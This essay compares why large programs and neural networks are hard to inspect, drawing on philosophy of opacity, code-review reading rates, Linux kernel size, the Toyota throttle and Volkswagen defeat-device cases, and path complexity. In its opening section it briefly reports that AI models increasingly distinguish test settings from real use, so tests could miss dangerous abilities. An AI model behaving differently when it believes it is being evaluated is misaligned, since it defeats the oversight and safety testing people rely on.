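# Why large programs and neural networks are hard to inspect, and whether the difficulty is of the same kind

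## What inspecting a program or a neural network involves

Inspecting a software system means examining its internals, rather than testing its outputs, to judge how it will behave. The internals of a conventional program are instructions in a programming language, which one person can write and another can read. A neural network, the technology behind today's chatbots and image generators, consists mostly of numbers set by training, an automated process that works through examples.

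Anyone with the files can read every line of a program and every number in a neural network. Past a certain size, though, nobody can tell from reading them what the system will do. Practical opacity is a name for this condition, in which the internals are all available but too large or complex for the available readers to understand. It affects the code of a climate model as well as the numbers in a language model, and people disagree about whether the difficulty is the same in both.

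Testing, the alternative to inspection, shows only what a system did with the inputs somebody tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI model will be in practice. Models also distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Looking inside a model might answer some of the questions that tests leave open, but the same experts say that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood.

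### From access to judgement

Inspecting a program or a neural network takes four steps. The reader gets access to the internals, reads them, works out how the parts together produce the behaviour, and then reaches a judgement, such as that the program will never open a valve while a pump is running. The reader can get stuck at any step.

If a company offers a model only through a website and keeps the file of numbers to itself, outsiders lack access and have nothing to read. With a large open system, they can get access and read the contents, but they have trouble understanding them. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or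 temperature in it. The tape would contain all the facts, but in terms that make the interesting ones nearly impossible to find.

Even experts who work with a system every day can misjudge it. The philosopher Creel gives an example from cosmology in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, built the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the outputs, they found coding errors in numerical integration that cosmologists had not known about, even though the whole field relied on the software.

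### What is in the files

Programmers divide source code into functions, which are named blocks that each do one job. A function for multiplying matrices takes in matrices and returns a matrix, and a programmer can use it without rereading its contents. Programmers also name the quantities in their code and leave comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. In many languages, source code can't run until a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The translation removes most of the names and all the comments, so a person who has only the machine code can see every instruction but has little to explain what the instructions are for.

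Programming languages are designed to hide the machine code, which can make some mistakes hard to find. Creel gives the example of Python's built-in integration functions, which accept several types of data but, for some types, return a number from a different calculation than the one the programmer intended. The mistake is hard to find by tracing the programmer's own code, because it comes from a mismatch between what the programmer assumed and what the language's developers wrote.

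A neural network arrives as two things: a short program and a large file of numbers. The program repeats one small operation many times. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, the basic part is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. In symbols:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

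The unit then applies a simple non-linear function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while the network's parameters, its weights and biases, stay fixed once training ends.

Units sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the one before it as input. With W for all the weights of a layer and g for its non-linear function, the program for running a simple network of any depth comes to this:

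```
a = the input
for each layer:
    a = g(W·a + b)
the answer is a
```

Leading models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which adds a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most at each point. This makes the program longer, but it is still tiny compared with the file of weights. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the activation of every unit in the layer before, so 1,000 units feeding 1,000 units require a million weights and a thousand biases. Doubling the width of both layers raises the total to just over four million without changing the program. A reader will therefore usually learn little from the code about why one network translates French and another sorts photographs.

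A neural network's weights are set by training, not written by a person. Training typically starts with random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this a great many times. The calculation is called backpropagation because it works backwards from the output through the layers.

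During training, the network comes to represent features, which are properties of the input that help with the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in an image network may pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. A programmer who wrote a face detector would probably name it, but training attaches no names, so a person looking for the face detector has only the network's numbers to examine.

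### One small function, written twice

Exclusive-or is a function of two bits that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In Python it takes three lines:

```
def exactly_one(a, b):    # do the bits differ?
    if a == b: return 0
    return 1
```

A reader gets the function's purpose from its name and comment and can check the logic in a few seconds. The check matters because the computer would run the function the same way under a misleading name.

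As a network, the function needs a layer between input and output. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a simple threshold cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the possible inputs along one straight line. Drawn as the corners of a square, the two inputs that should give 1 lie diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the remaining two. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution with two units in the middle layer, h₁ and h₂, one output unit y, and nine parameters:

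h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

There are only four possible inputs, so the complete behaviour fits in a small table.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before ReLU | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The table records a reading of the network. Understanding the network also requires noticing that h₁ counts the ones, that h₂ stays at zero unless both bits are 1, and that the output is the count minus 2 when both bits are 1. A reader who notices this can predict the output without doing the arithmetic. They can also see that the middle layer's purpose is to send (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, after which a single straight line is enough.

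The same understanding also lets us predict the network's output for inputs that are not in the table. The output depends only on the sum of x₁ and x₂. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2, and is 0 everywhere else. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, the network gives 1, while the Python function finds two equal values and returns 0. The program and the network therefore agree on bits but can differ on fractions, which a test on all four legitimate inputs would never have shown.

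A weight also means very little alone. Multiplying both weights and the bias of h₂ by ten and changing the −2 in the last line to −0.2 leaves the network's output the same for every input. Jurafsky and Martin similarly note that the weights they print for single units that compute "and" and "or" are one choice out of infinitely many. This doesn't make such a small network harder to follow. It has only nine numbers, and anyone who knows school arithmetic can follow it as completely as the program.

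### Opaque to whom?

Most philosophers in this area start from a definition that Humphreys gave when writing about computer simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

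Both definitions mention X, the agent, because a process is always opaque to somebody. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* explains that plain epistemic opacity depends on what the agent happens to know, which can change, while essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities. The three lines above are opaque to a person who has never seen Python, but an hour's lesson would fix that. No lesson will enable an unaided human to check billions of multiplications one at a time. San Pedro also argues that opacity comes in degrees, since one process can be harder to know than another, and one agent can be better placed to know it than the next. That seems right, and it suits the study of programs and neural networks, where the interesting changes come with size.

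What is relevant also depends on the agent. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another finds too trivial to mention. An engineer looking for a fault and a patient who wants the reason for a diagnosis need to know different elements of the same computation.

Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel objects to the part about speed. Even the simplest calculation runs too fast to watch, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The obstacle is size, because checking a long computation step by step could take more than a human lifetime. The two views are closer than they look, since Humphreys rejects arguments about what someone could do "in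 principle", given unlimited time or an infinitely fast machine, and wants philosophers to ask what agents can do in practice. Practical opacity likewise depends on what actual readers can do in the time they have.

Creel's second, deeper objection is that following one run from input to output does not make a system transparent, even if the reader gets through every step. Some programs have a path that anyone could trace because it ends at once in an error message, and it would be odd to call the whole program transparent for that reason. Tracing every path would be better, but with unlimited possible inputs, a reader needs to know how the parts relate to be sure of having covered every path, and tracing was supposed to provide that knowledge.

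### Causes of opacity and kinds of transparency

In a widely cited 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. The first is that companies and governments keep their systems secret, and the second is that most people lack the skill to read code. The third is a mismatch of scale between machine learning, which works by mathematical optimisation over a huge number of quantities, and the way people reason and look for meaning. A court can order disclosure and a school can teach programming, but an expert with full access to the files still faces the mismatch. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this mismatch as a variant of Humphreys' epistemic opacity, and it is the cause that matters for comparing programs with networks.

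Creel sets secrecy and lack of skill aside for the same reason and asks what a skilled person might still fail to know. Her answer separates three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the general rules that take it from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries that algorithm out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, on a particular machine, with particular data.

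A person can have any of these without the others. Over the years, climate models accumulate kludges, which are local fixes that make the software work but have no theoretical basis. A modeller may have a tidy but wrong account of the algorithm because the kludges have changed what the program computes. Run transparency can fail even when the code is flawless. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, and reading the program would not reveal this.

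Networks fit this scheme awkwardly. They involve two algorithms, the training algorithm, which people wrote and understand, and the one that training produces. Creel observes that in a small network, someone with the weights and an image could trace the responses of thousands of neurons through the layers to the classification. In that sense they would know how the code works, but they still could not say why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed. They would lack functional transparency for the trained algorithm.

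Partial knowledge can still be useful. Researchers at Google altered pictures of random noise, step by step, until an image network classed them as dumbbells. The resulting dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had rarely, if ever, shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it exposed a fact about the data. It did not show which neurons to change, and she notes that researchers usually deal with such a fault by retraining on better pictures.

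### Is it only size?

A network with nine parameters is as easy to inspect as a three-line program. At some point between that size and the billions of parameters in a modern language model, networks stop being easy to inspect. Programs also become harder to inspect as they grow, from three lines that anyone can check to millions that no one person has read. Are large networks hard to inspect only because of their size, or is there another cause?

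Larger programs and networks are harder to inspect for reasons beyond the amount there is to read. The number of execution paths through a program may rise far faster than the number of lines, and individual neurons in a large network may no longer each represent one thing, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If effects like these account for all of the difficulty, a network is opaque in the same way as a very large program. Creel gives some reason to doubt this. She calls the structural opacity of a big climate or cosmology simulation an accident of size and accretion, and thinks a smaller program of the same sort would be easier to understand. A map of the parts and their connections helps with such a simulation, but she thinks one would not be enough for a deep neural network, because the parts are tiny, simple and very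 numerous. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, likewise trace the opacity of simulations to complexity and discuss the opacity of deep learning under a separate heading. Burrell's mismatch could support either view, since it involves both a huge number of quantities and a form that does not suit human reasoning.

The exclusive-or network does not settle the question, because it differs from a large model in more than size. Jurafsky and Martin specified its weights directly, which is part of the reason the roles of h₁ and h₂ are easy to see. A language model's weights come from training, and why the model gives a particular answer is a separate question from why training produced those weights.

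## How long it takes people to read a large codebase

Reading time is the simplest difficulty in inspecting a program and the easiest to measure. Software engineers have timed people reading code since the 1970s. A codebase is the full source code of a system or an organisation, and anyone can count the lines in an open one. Dividing the line count by the reading speed gives a first estimate of how long it would take to read the whole codebase.

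### How fast people can read and still find faults

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used to catch errors before testing. Four people normally take part: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour for systems software such as an operating system. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code aloud while the team looks for errors. They cover every piece of logic and every branch at least once, at about 150 lines an hour. Fagan advises stopping after two hours, because most teams then start to find fewer errors.

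One of Fagan's examples is a business program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna in 1975. The team read 539 statements an hour in the code inspection meetings, much faster than the rate for systems software. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another eight per thousand. No more appeared in six months of use, so the inspections caught 82 per cent of the known errors. Fagan warns that such results depend on many factors and do not represent every situation.

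Later figures from industry suggest that people find less when they read too much or too fast. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they took on more than 200 lines at a time. The blog mikeconley.ca quotes a study in which reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases. Speed may not be the whole cause, since simple code is quicker to read and may also have fewer defects. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) addresses part of this problem by combining data from several hundred inspections with the results of later testing, which reveals some of the defects that readers missed. Its model relates the effort spent per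 thousand lines to how effective the inspection is, and managers have used it to set reading speeds.

The blog recommends reviewing about 200 lines and stopping within an hour. A speed of 200 lines an hour is reasonable for a careful reader. It is slightly faster than Fagan's rates for systems software and less than half the speed at which the reviewers in the industrial study did badly.

### Reading in ordinary work

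Unlike Fagan's inspectors, programmers at work often have to find the right code themselves and understand it without its author present. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, a total of 3,148 working hours. The developers worked on seven projects of between 300,000 and 10 million lines. Software on their computers logged what they did in each application and sorted the time into categories. On average, they spent about 58 per cent of their time understanding programs, 24 per cent navigating to the right place and 5 per cent editing code.

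Earlier studies found that understanding took anywhere from 35 per cent of the time, in an experiment with ten people, to 70 per cent, among 18 people who were mostly students, so the share depends a good deal on the method. The 58 per cent reported by Xia and colleagues also includes time spent reading documents and web pages. Still, the gap between 58 and 5 per cent is so wide that these developers almost certainly spend far longer reading than writing.

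The same researchers examined 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Comments were missing or too thin in 46 per cent of the sessions, names were meaningless in 38 per cent, and very long classes or functions (a class is a bundle of related functions and data) slowed the reader in 32 per cent. One programmer had named five file readers "br1" to "br5", and developers kept going back to the definitions to remember which was which. A neural network's weights have no names or comments, so anyone reading them faces the two most common problems that these developers met in the code itself.

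*Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the number of lines in a function correlates strongly with earlier measures of how hard code is to understand. Some effects that researchers attributed to other properties of code may therefore be effects of length.

### The sum for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers and on Android phones. On 1 November 2026 it had 41.6 million lines, according to figures from the news site Phoronix in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About 31.4 million were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines. The total depends on the counting tool. For *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk ran four tools on an earlier version and got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million, partly because the tool with the lowest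 total skips a file format that describes hardware. The kernel had 20 million lines in mid-2015, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*.

Reading the kernel's 40 million lines once, at 200 lines an hour, would take 200,000 hours. That is 100 years for someone who reads full-time, 2,000 hours a year.

Company codebases can be much larger. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) says Google's single shared repository holds billions of lines, and *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) gives more than 500 million for the advertising business alone. *How They Did It*, a paper on engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, cites a figure of 100 million lines for the code a premium car can contain.

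| Codebase | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan's Aetna program | 4,439 | 22 | 0.01 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 200,000 | 100 |
| Software in a premium car | 100 million | 500,000 | 250 |
| Google Ads | 500 million | 2.5 million | 1,250 |
| Each billion lines of Google's repository | 1 billion | 5 million | 2,500 |

These times are for one person reading alone. Fagan's four-person procedure takes about 59 hours of work per thousand lines, counting preparation and meetings. At that rate, the kernel's 31.4 million lines of actual code would take more than 900 working years.

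The calculation also assumes that the code doesn't change. At this speed one person reads 400,000 lines a year, but Command Linux reports that developers added 3.69 million lines to the kernel in 2024 and removed 1.49 million. They added lines about nine times as fast as one person could read them, so a lone reader would never finish. A hundred people could read the existing code in a year, and nine or ten more could read that year's additions.

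People also have to reread code when it changes. Fagan says the team should reinspect all of the material if programmers have reworked more than five per cent of it. Even without changes, a line often makes sense only together with definitions in other files, so readers go back and forth, which partly explains why navigation took so much time in the study by Xia and colleagues. A hundred readers would also have to combine what they learned into one judgement, which is feasible only if the code is modular, meaning that people can understand its parts separately.

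The sum is too high in another respect, because more than half of the kernel consists of drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, and any one computer uses only a few of them. The driver for AMD graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, many of them program-generated hardware definitions. Someone who wants to know how one server will behave can skip most of the driver code if they can tell which parts the server uses.

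### Toyota's throttle software

In 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a freeway off-ramp in Oklahoma and crashed, seriously injuring the driver and killing her passenger. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the accelerator when she meant to brake. In the lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs' lawyers relied on Michael Barr, an expert on embedded software (the kind that runs inside machines), who had read the code that controlled the throttle.

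Barr and his colleagues read Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he had led a team of seven experienced engineers since January 2012. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, put the time spent with the code at about 18 months. According to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a news report in Middleboro Review, Barr spent about 15 months and 2,000 hours on hundreds of thousands of lines and wrote an 800-page report. At 200 lines an hour, 2,000 hours would cover 400,000 lines, so the news report's figures roughly fit the rate from the review studies, although some of those hours must have gone on other work. His firm, Barr Group, says the whole team reviewed millions of lines.

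The software in the 2005 Camry runs 24 tasks, which are small programs that share a processor. According to the slides, one of them, "Task X", works out how far to open the throttle and also contains all five modes meant to make the car safe after a fault. A single flipped bit in the wrong place in memory can stop a task. If Task X stops, the accelerator pedal has no effect, the throttle can stick open, and the safe modes stop working. The computer has a watchdog, a timer that restarts it when the software hangs, but for most tasks it could not detect that the task had stopped. In one vehicle test, a car with a set speed of 68 miles an hour went past 90 after a task stopped, and no safety feature acted for 30 seconds.

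The program was also unusually hard to read. It had more than 11,000 global variables, stored values that any part of a program can read or change. A reader may have to check code all over the program to know what one of them will hold. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that a Toyota programmer called the engine software "spaghetti-like" in a 2007 document.

NASA engineers had already examined parts of the code on behalf of the US road-safety regulator. Their report, published in early 2011, described bugs but no software fault that accounted for the accidents. Barr stresses that NASA did not rule one out, and he attributes much of the difference between the two reviews to wrong or missing information. Toyota told NASA that the software used at most 41 per cent of its stack, the memory in which running functions keep their working data. Barr calculated 94 per cent, not counting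 functions that call themselves, which can use more. NASA's report also said that the main processor's memory could correct flipped bits, but Koopman (2014), another expert for the plaintiffs, cites trial testimony that the 2005 model had no such protection. NASA never received the source code for a second chip that monitors the main processor, and Toyota did not have a copy either.

If Barr is right, NASA's engineers could have read every line they had and still reached the wrong conclusion. Whether a flipped bit can stop a task depends partly on the memory chip, which the source code does not describe.

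Barr's slides present one side's case in a lawsuit. Toyota's witness said that all software has bugs and that the question is whether a bug matters. After a long expert review, Barr conceded that he still could not identify with certainty the defect behind this crash, because restarting the car erases the evidence. He thought the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. Smerta reports in *Toyota's Killer Firmware* that in October 2013 the jury found the software defective and responsible for the crash, though a verdict does not settle a technical question.

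### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The cars contained a defeat device, software that recognised official tests and turned off some emission controls the rest of the time. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about a dozen such models over at least six years.

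In 2017 Contag and colleagues described how the software worked. They did not have the source code, so they worked out by hand what parts of the firmware did. Firmware here means the machine code stored in the engine's control computer, which was built by the supplier Bosch. They also had Bosch's function sheets, which diagram each unit of the software and name its variables and settings. Bosch does not publish these, but copies circulate among enthusiasts who modify their engines. The researchers could not be certain that their copies were authentic, though they saw no sign of tampering. One of them, Felix Domke, had already helped to analyse the device in a Volkswagen Sharan.

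A car's software may run to 100 million lines, but the researchers knew roughly what to look for. Official emissions tests follow a fixed, public schedule. The American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Software that recognises such a test has to compare the current drive with that schedule, and Volkswagen's used the time and distance travelled, among other things. To cheat, the software also has to change one of the few systems that affect emissions, such as the one that feeds exhaust gas back into the engine. A reader can therefore start from those inputs and outputs and ignore almost everything else. The function sheets help to identify the stored numbers.

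After finding the device once, the team could automate the search. They wrote CurveDiff, a program that detects the Volkswagen device in firmware and extracts its settings. It examined 926 firmware images and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, across eight years of versions. This worked because the versions had so much in common. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code. Carmakers switched it on by entering particular settings, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

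The other 520 images may still contain a defeat device, because CurveDiff looks for one known design. The same researchers found a different device, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. To show that a car has no defeat device, an inspector would have to understand everything that could affect its emissions, which is much closer to the full reading in the table.

Looking for one thing is fast because the reader can skip the rest. One developer in the study by Xia and colleagues spent 30 minutes looking for a bug in a class of more than 2,000 lines. That is more than 4,000 lines an hour, which is much too fast to check every line. Barr's team had readable source code, but their question was much broader than Contag's, because almost any fault in the software or the memory might have opened the throttle.

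### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Until recently, how fast people could write code limited how much there was to read. AI has loosened that limit. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share at Google was 25 per cent in 2024. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some of the company's projects, and Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and none shows how much of the code a person has read or understood. Google still uses peer review for changes to its repository, according to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*.

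The effect on readers is easier to see in Linux, which developers build in public. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepts most of the changes for each new version during a short period called the merge window. Phoronix counted 12,468 changes in the window for version 7.0 and 19,671 for version 7.4, a rise of 58 per cent within 2026. Phoronix attributes the recent surge to AI.

That explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the rise it accounts for. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds thinks AI might not be the only cause. Developers may also have hurried to get their work into 7.4 because they expect it to receive long-term support. Torvalds was mostly joking when he blamed AI for the size of an earlier version, and *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody checked, although contributors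 have a label for changes made with AI help. In April, LWN (2026) found that label on only 105 of more than 12,000 changes waiting to go in, though contributors may not always use it. Jakub Kicinski, who deals with patches as a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in one stream looked like low-priority work driven by AI. His estimate covers just one part of the kernel.

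Kicinski also described himself and his fellow maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). The 7.4 merge window added nearly half a million lines of code, not counting comments and blanks. Reading them once at 200 lines an hour would take about 2,500 hours. The merge windows for 7.3 and 7.4 closed about nine weeks apart, so keeping up would have taken seven people reading full-time. The maintainers already use AI models to help with reviews, though Kicinski cautions that the models "can only do so much".

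AI-written code may also be harder to inspect, regardless of its volume, because there may be nobody who can explain it. In Fagan's meetings, the programmer who wrote the code could usually explain it to everyone else. If an AI model wrote the code and the person submitting it has only skimmed it, somebody has to study it from scratch, at about 125 lines an hour, before anyone at the meeting can explain it.

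## Why a program's possible runs outgrow its length, and how modular design helps

Reading a program through takes time proportional to its length. But to know what the program will do, a reader also has to consider how its lines can combine when it runs. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the program's length, so doubling the length can square the number of ways the program can run.

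A program's possible runs outgrow its length because of branches, which are instructions such as "if the mass is under 10 units, skip to line 100". A path is one route a run can take from start to end, and the number of possible paths is the program's path complexity.

### From 1,000 lines to 10³⁰ paths

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, use path complexity to argue that scientists cannot know how errors are distributed in most of the software they rely on. They start with a program's control-flow graph, a diagram with arrows from each instruction to those that can follow it, and count the routes through it. One two-way branch gives two paths, two branches give four, and three give eight. A program with M lines and a two-way branch every N lines has M/N branches, so:

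number of paths = 2^(M/N)

Symons and Horner estimate that real software averages about one branch every ten lines. The table shows the consequences if somebody could design, run and check one test per second, which Symons and Horner consider faster than people can work.

| Lines | Branches | Paths | Time to test every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 200 | 20 | 1 million | 12 days |
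| 300 | 30 | 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 400 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

For the 1,000-line program, that is about 10¹³ times the life of the universe. Many scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

Symons and Horner argue that testing every path is the only general way to learn how a program's errors are distributed. Scientists who use no software can often estimate the distribution of errors from about 100 measurements. That method requires the errors to behave like random variables, and they say a program's branches remove any guarantee of this. A program might be right for a mass of 9.9 units and wrong for a mass of 10, because it runs different code once the mass reaches 10. They add that even if the errors did follow a normal distribution, confirming it would take a sample that grows exponentially with the number of paths.

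They conclude that nobody can, in general, characterise the distribution of errors in a program of more than about 300 lines. This figure comes from equating 2³⁰ with roughly 10⁸ paths, which they think a team could test in five to ten years. 2³⁰ is actually about 10⁹, but the mistake makes little difference, because at one test per second, ten years would be enough to test every path in a program of about 280 lines.

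### McCabe's smaller count

Programmers had noticed the problem much earlier. *A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) describes a 50-line program with 25 "if" statements in a row, which could have 33.5 million paths. Some companies tried to keep programs manageable by limiting their length, and this one would have met IBM's limit of 50 lines. But McCabe found the total number of paths impractical as a measure of complexity, and any program with a loop may have infinitely many.

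McCabe instead counts independent paths, the smallest set from which one can build every other path by adding and subtracting. A program with only two-way branches has one more independent path than it has branches. His 50-line example has 26 independent paths, and the 1,000-line program has 101.

The difference between 101 and 10³⁰ is easier to see in a program with two branches:

```
x = 1
if a: x = 0
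y = 10
if b: y = y / x
```

The program has four paths, since a and b can each be true or false, but only three are independent. If we count how often each path uses each arrow in the graph, the counts for the path where both are true equal the counts for the path where only a is true, plus those for the path where only b is true, minus those for the path where neither is. A tester could run the other three paths and see no error, even though the program divides by zero when both are true.

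Similarly, 101 tests could take every branch of the 1,000-line program in both directions and still miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of branches. McCabe's number is a better guide to how much structure a reader has to learn. He asked programmers to keep each module, or separate part of a program, to a complexity of ten or less, except where it chose among many independent cases. He measured 24 subroutines from a real-time graphics system, several of which scored between 16 and 64. Project members had picked them because they were troublesome, and the members' ranking by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one project and a selected set of subroutines.

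### How far the argument reaches

The formula 2^(M/N) is exact only if the branches come one after another and every combination can occur. Suppose a program checks whether a mass is under 10 and later whether it is under 5. The graph has four routes, but the program can follow only three of them, because no mass is under 5 without being under 10. If a program makes 100 checks and stops with an error message at the first failure, it has 101 paths, not 2¹⁰⁰. Loops can push the number of paths above the formula's estimate, since a single branch inside a loop that repeats 100 times can produce 2¹⁰⁰ paths in a few lines. The formula is only a rough guide to any particular program. Still, large programs have so many branches that testing every possible path would be hopeless even if most combinations never occurred.

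Neural networks branch too. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either active or outputs zero, so 100 units could have as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states. The number of possible paths alone is therefore no reason to think that large networks are hard to inspect in a different way from large programs.

The claim that testing must be exhaustive is harder to defend. Testers can estimate how often a program fails in ordinary use by sampling runs at random from that use. If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is very probably below one in 1,000, however many paths the program has. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, reply to a similar proposal that such statistics describe the behaviour observed during the trial, not the software itself. That is a fair warning about rare inputs and changed conditions, but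 users often need a failure rate under known conditions, and the 2014 paper accepts that testing can sometimes certify a program for specific conditions.

According to Symons and Horner, even if a computer could run each test in the time light takes to travel one metre, testing the 1,000-line program would still take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe. Running tests in parallel helps only a limited amount, because a computer has to collect the results and some software, such as a climate simulation, has to run in sequence. Engineers therefore choose which paths to test. *softwareRisk*, a CRAN package for the statistical language R, ranks chains of function calls in scientific models by how complex the functions are and how far an error could spread.

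Another option is to reason about many paths at once. In model checking, a program searches a mathematical model of a system for any state that breaks a stated requirement. Symons and Horner object that the software must be shown to fit the model, which can take as long as testing every path. Yet their 2019 paper reports that model checkers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. States and paths are different, but this shows that a complete check can be possible even when the number of possibilities is huge. The paper argues only that no method can verify all software, which also follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop.

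Two philosophers commented on the 2014 paper when it appeared. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts its main argument but denies that it sets software apart, because physicists cannot test every case of a law either. He compares a program's untested paths to the problem of induction, which is how a limited number of observations can justify a general law. I see no fault in the comparison, but induction is riskier with software.

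 Physicists usually expect similar cases to behave alike, whereas two nearly identical inputs can send a program through unrelated code.

Primiero, in *On the ontology of the computing process*, is more sympathetic but notes that the importance of branches depends on the programming language. Haskell programmers, for example, rely on "if" statements less than Java or C programmers do. The original paper partly anticipates this point, since any general-purpose language must have some way to express the equivalent of a branch. Primiero also mentions certified programming, in which a proof establishes in advance that every run will be correct.

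In their reply, Symons and Horner agree with Angius that static analysers, tools that examine code without running it, are powerful and that programmers use them too little, but they argue that these tools cannot account for values that arise only when the program runs. They also restate their thesis that no known method completely describes the errors in software in every case of interest. This thesis is much weaker than the claim that nobody can know how reliable a particular 400-line program is.

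### Poor architecture or sheer size?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that large software is opaque because of how people build it, not because of its size. He agrees that nobody can check every path but calls such checking "unnecessary in well architected software". If developers divide a system into manageable parts, they can find and correct errors in one part without following whole runs. If they take short cuts to get the system working, they build up technical debt, which later leads to errors and maintenance work.

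His main evidence is a 2011 study by Li and colleagues, which examined defect records from six releases of a large commercial system over 17 years. Defects that spanned several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to fix as those in a single component, and they were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. About 80 per cent of these defects were concentrated in 20 per cent of the components.

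The study supports Newman's view that connections between parts make faults harder to fix. It doesn't show that a well-designed system stays easy to understand at any size, and a defect in several places naturally needs more changes than a defect in one. Toyota's throttle software fits his account better than most examples, because its 11,000 global variables let distant parts of the program affect one another.

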